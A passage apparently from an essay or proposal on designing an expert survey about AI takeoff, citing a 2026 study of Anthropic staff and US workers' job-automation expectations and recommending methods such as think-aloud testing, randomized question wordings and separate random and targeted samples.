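The conditional forecasts can separate disagreement about what will happen from disagreement about what would follow if it did. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be capable of at least 80% of their present job by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was very similar in strength. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow from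 it. People who disagree about takeoff might likewise agree about what a six-month lead would mean, and disagree only about whether any company will get one.

AI Impacts' methods would suit the rest of a takeoff survey. It tests its questions by asking people to explain aloud what they think each one means as they take the survey. It also gives different wordings to random groups, so a takeoff survey could ask half its respondents for percentages and half for odds. The organisers should invite a random sample of conference authors to learn how common each view is, and separately invite people known for strong positions. Mixing the two groups would make strong views look more common than they are.

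Two readers who haven't seen each other's work should then compare the open answers with the list and mark any reason that isn't on it. Many of these will be too short to understand, so the form should let respondents leave an address for a follow-up interview.
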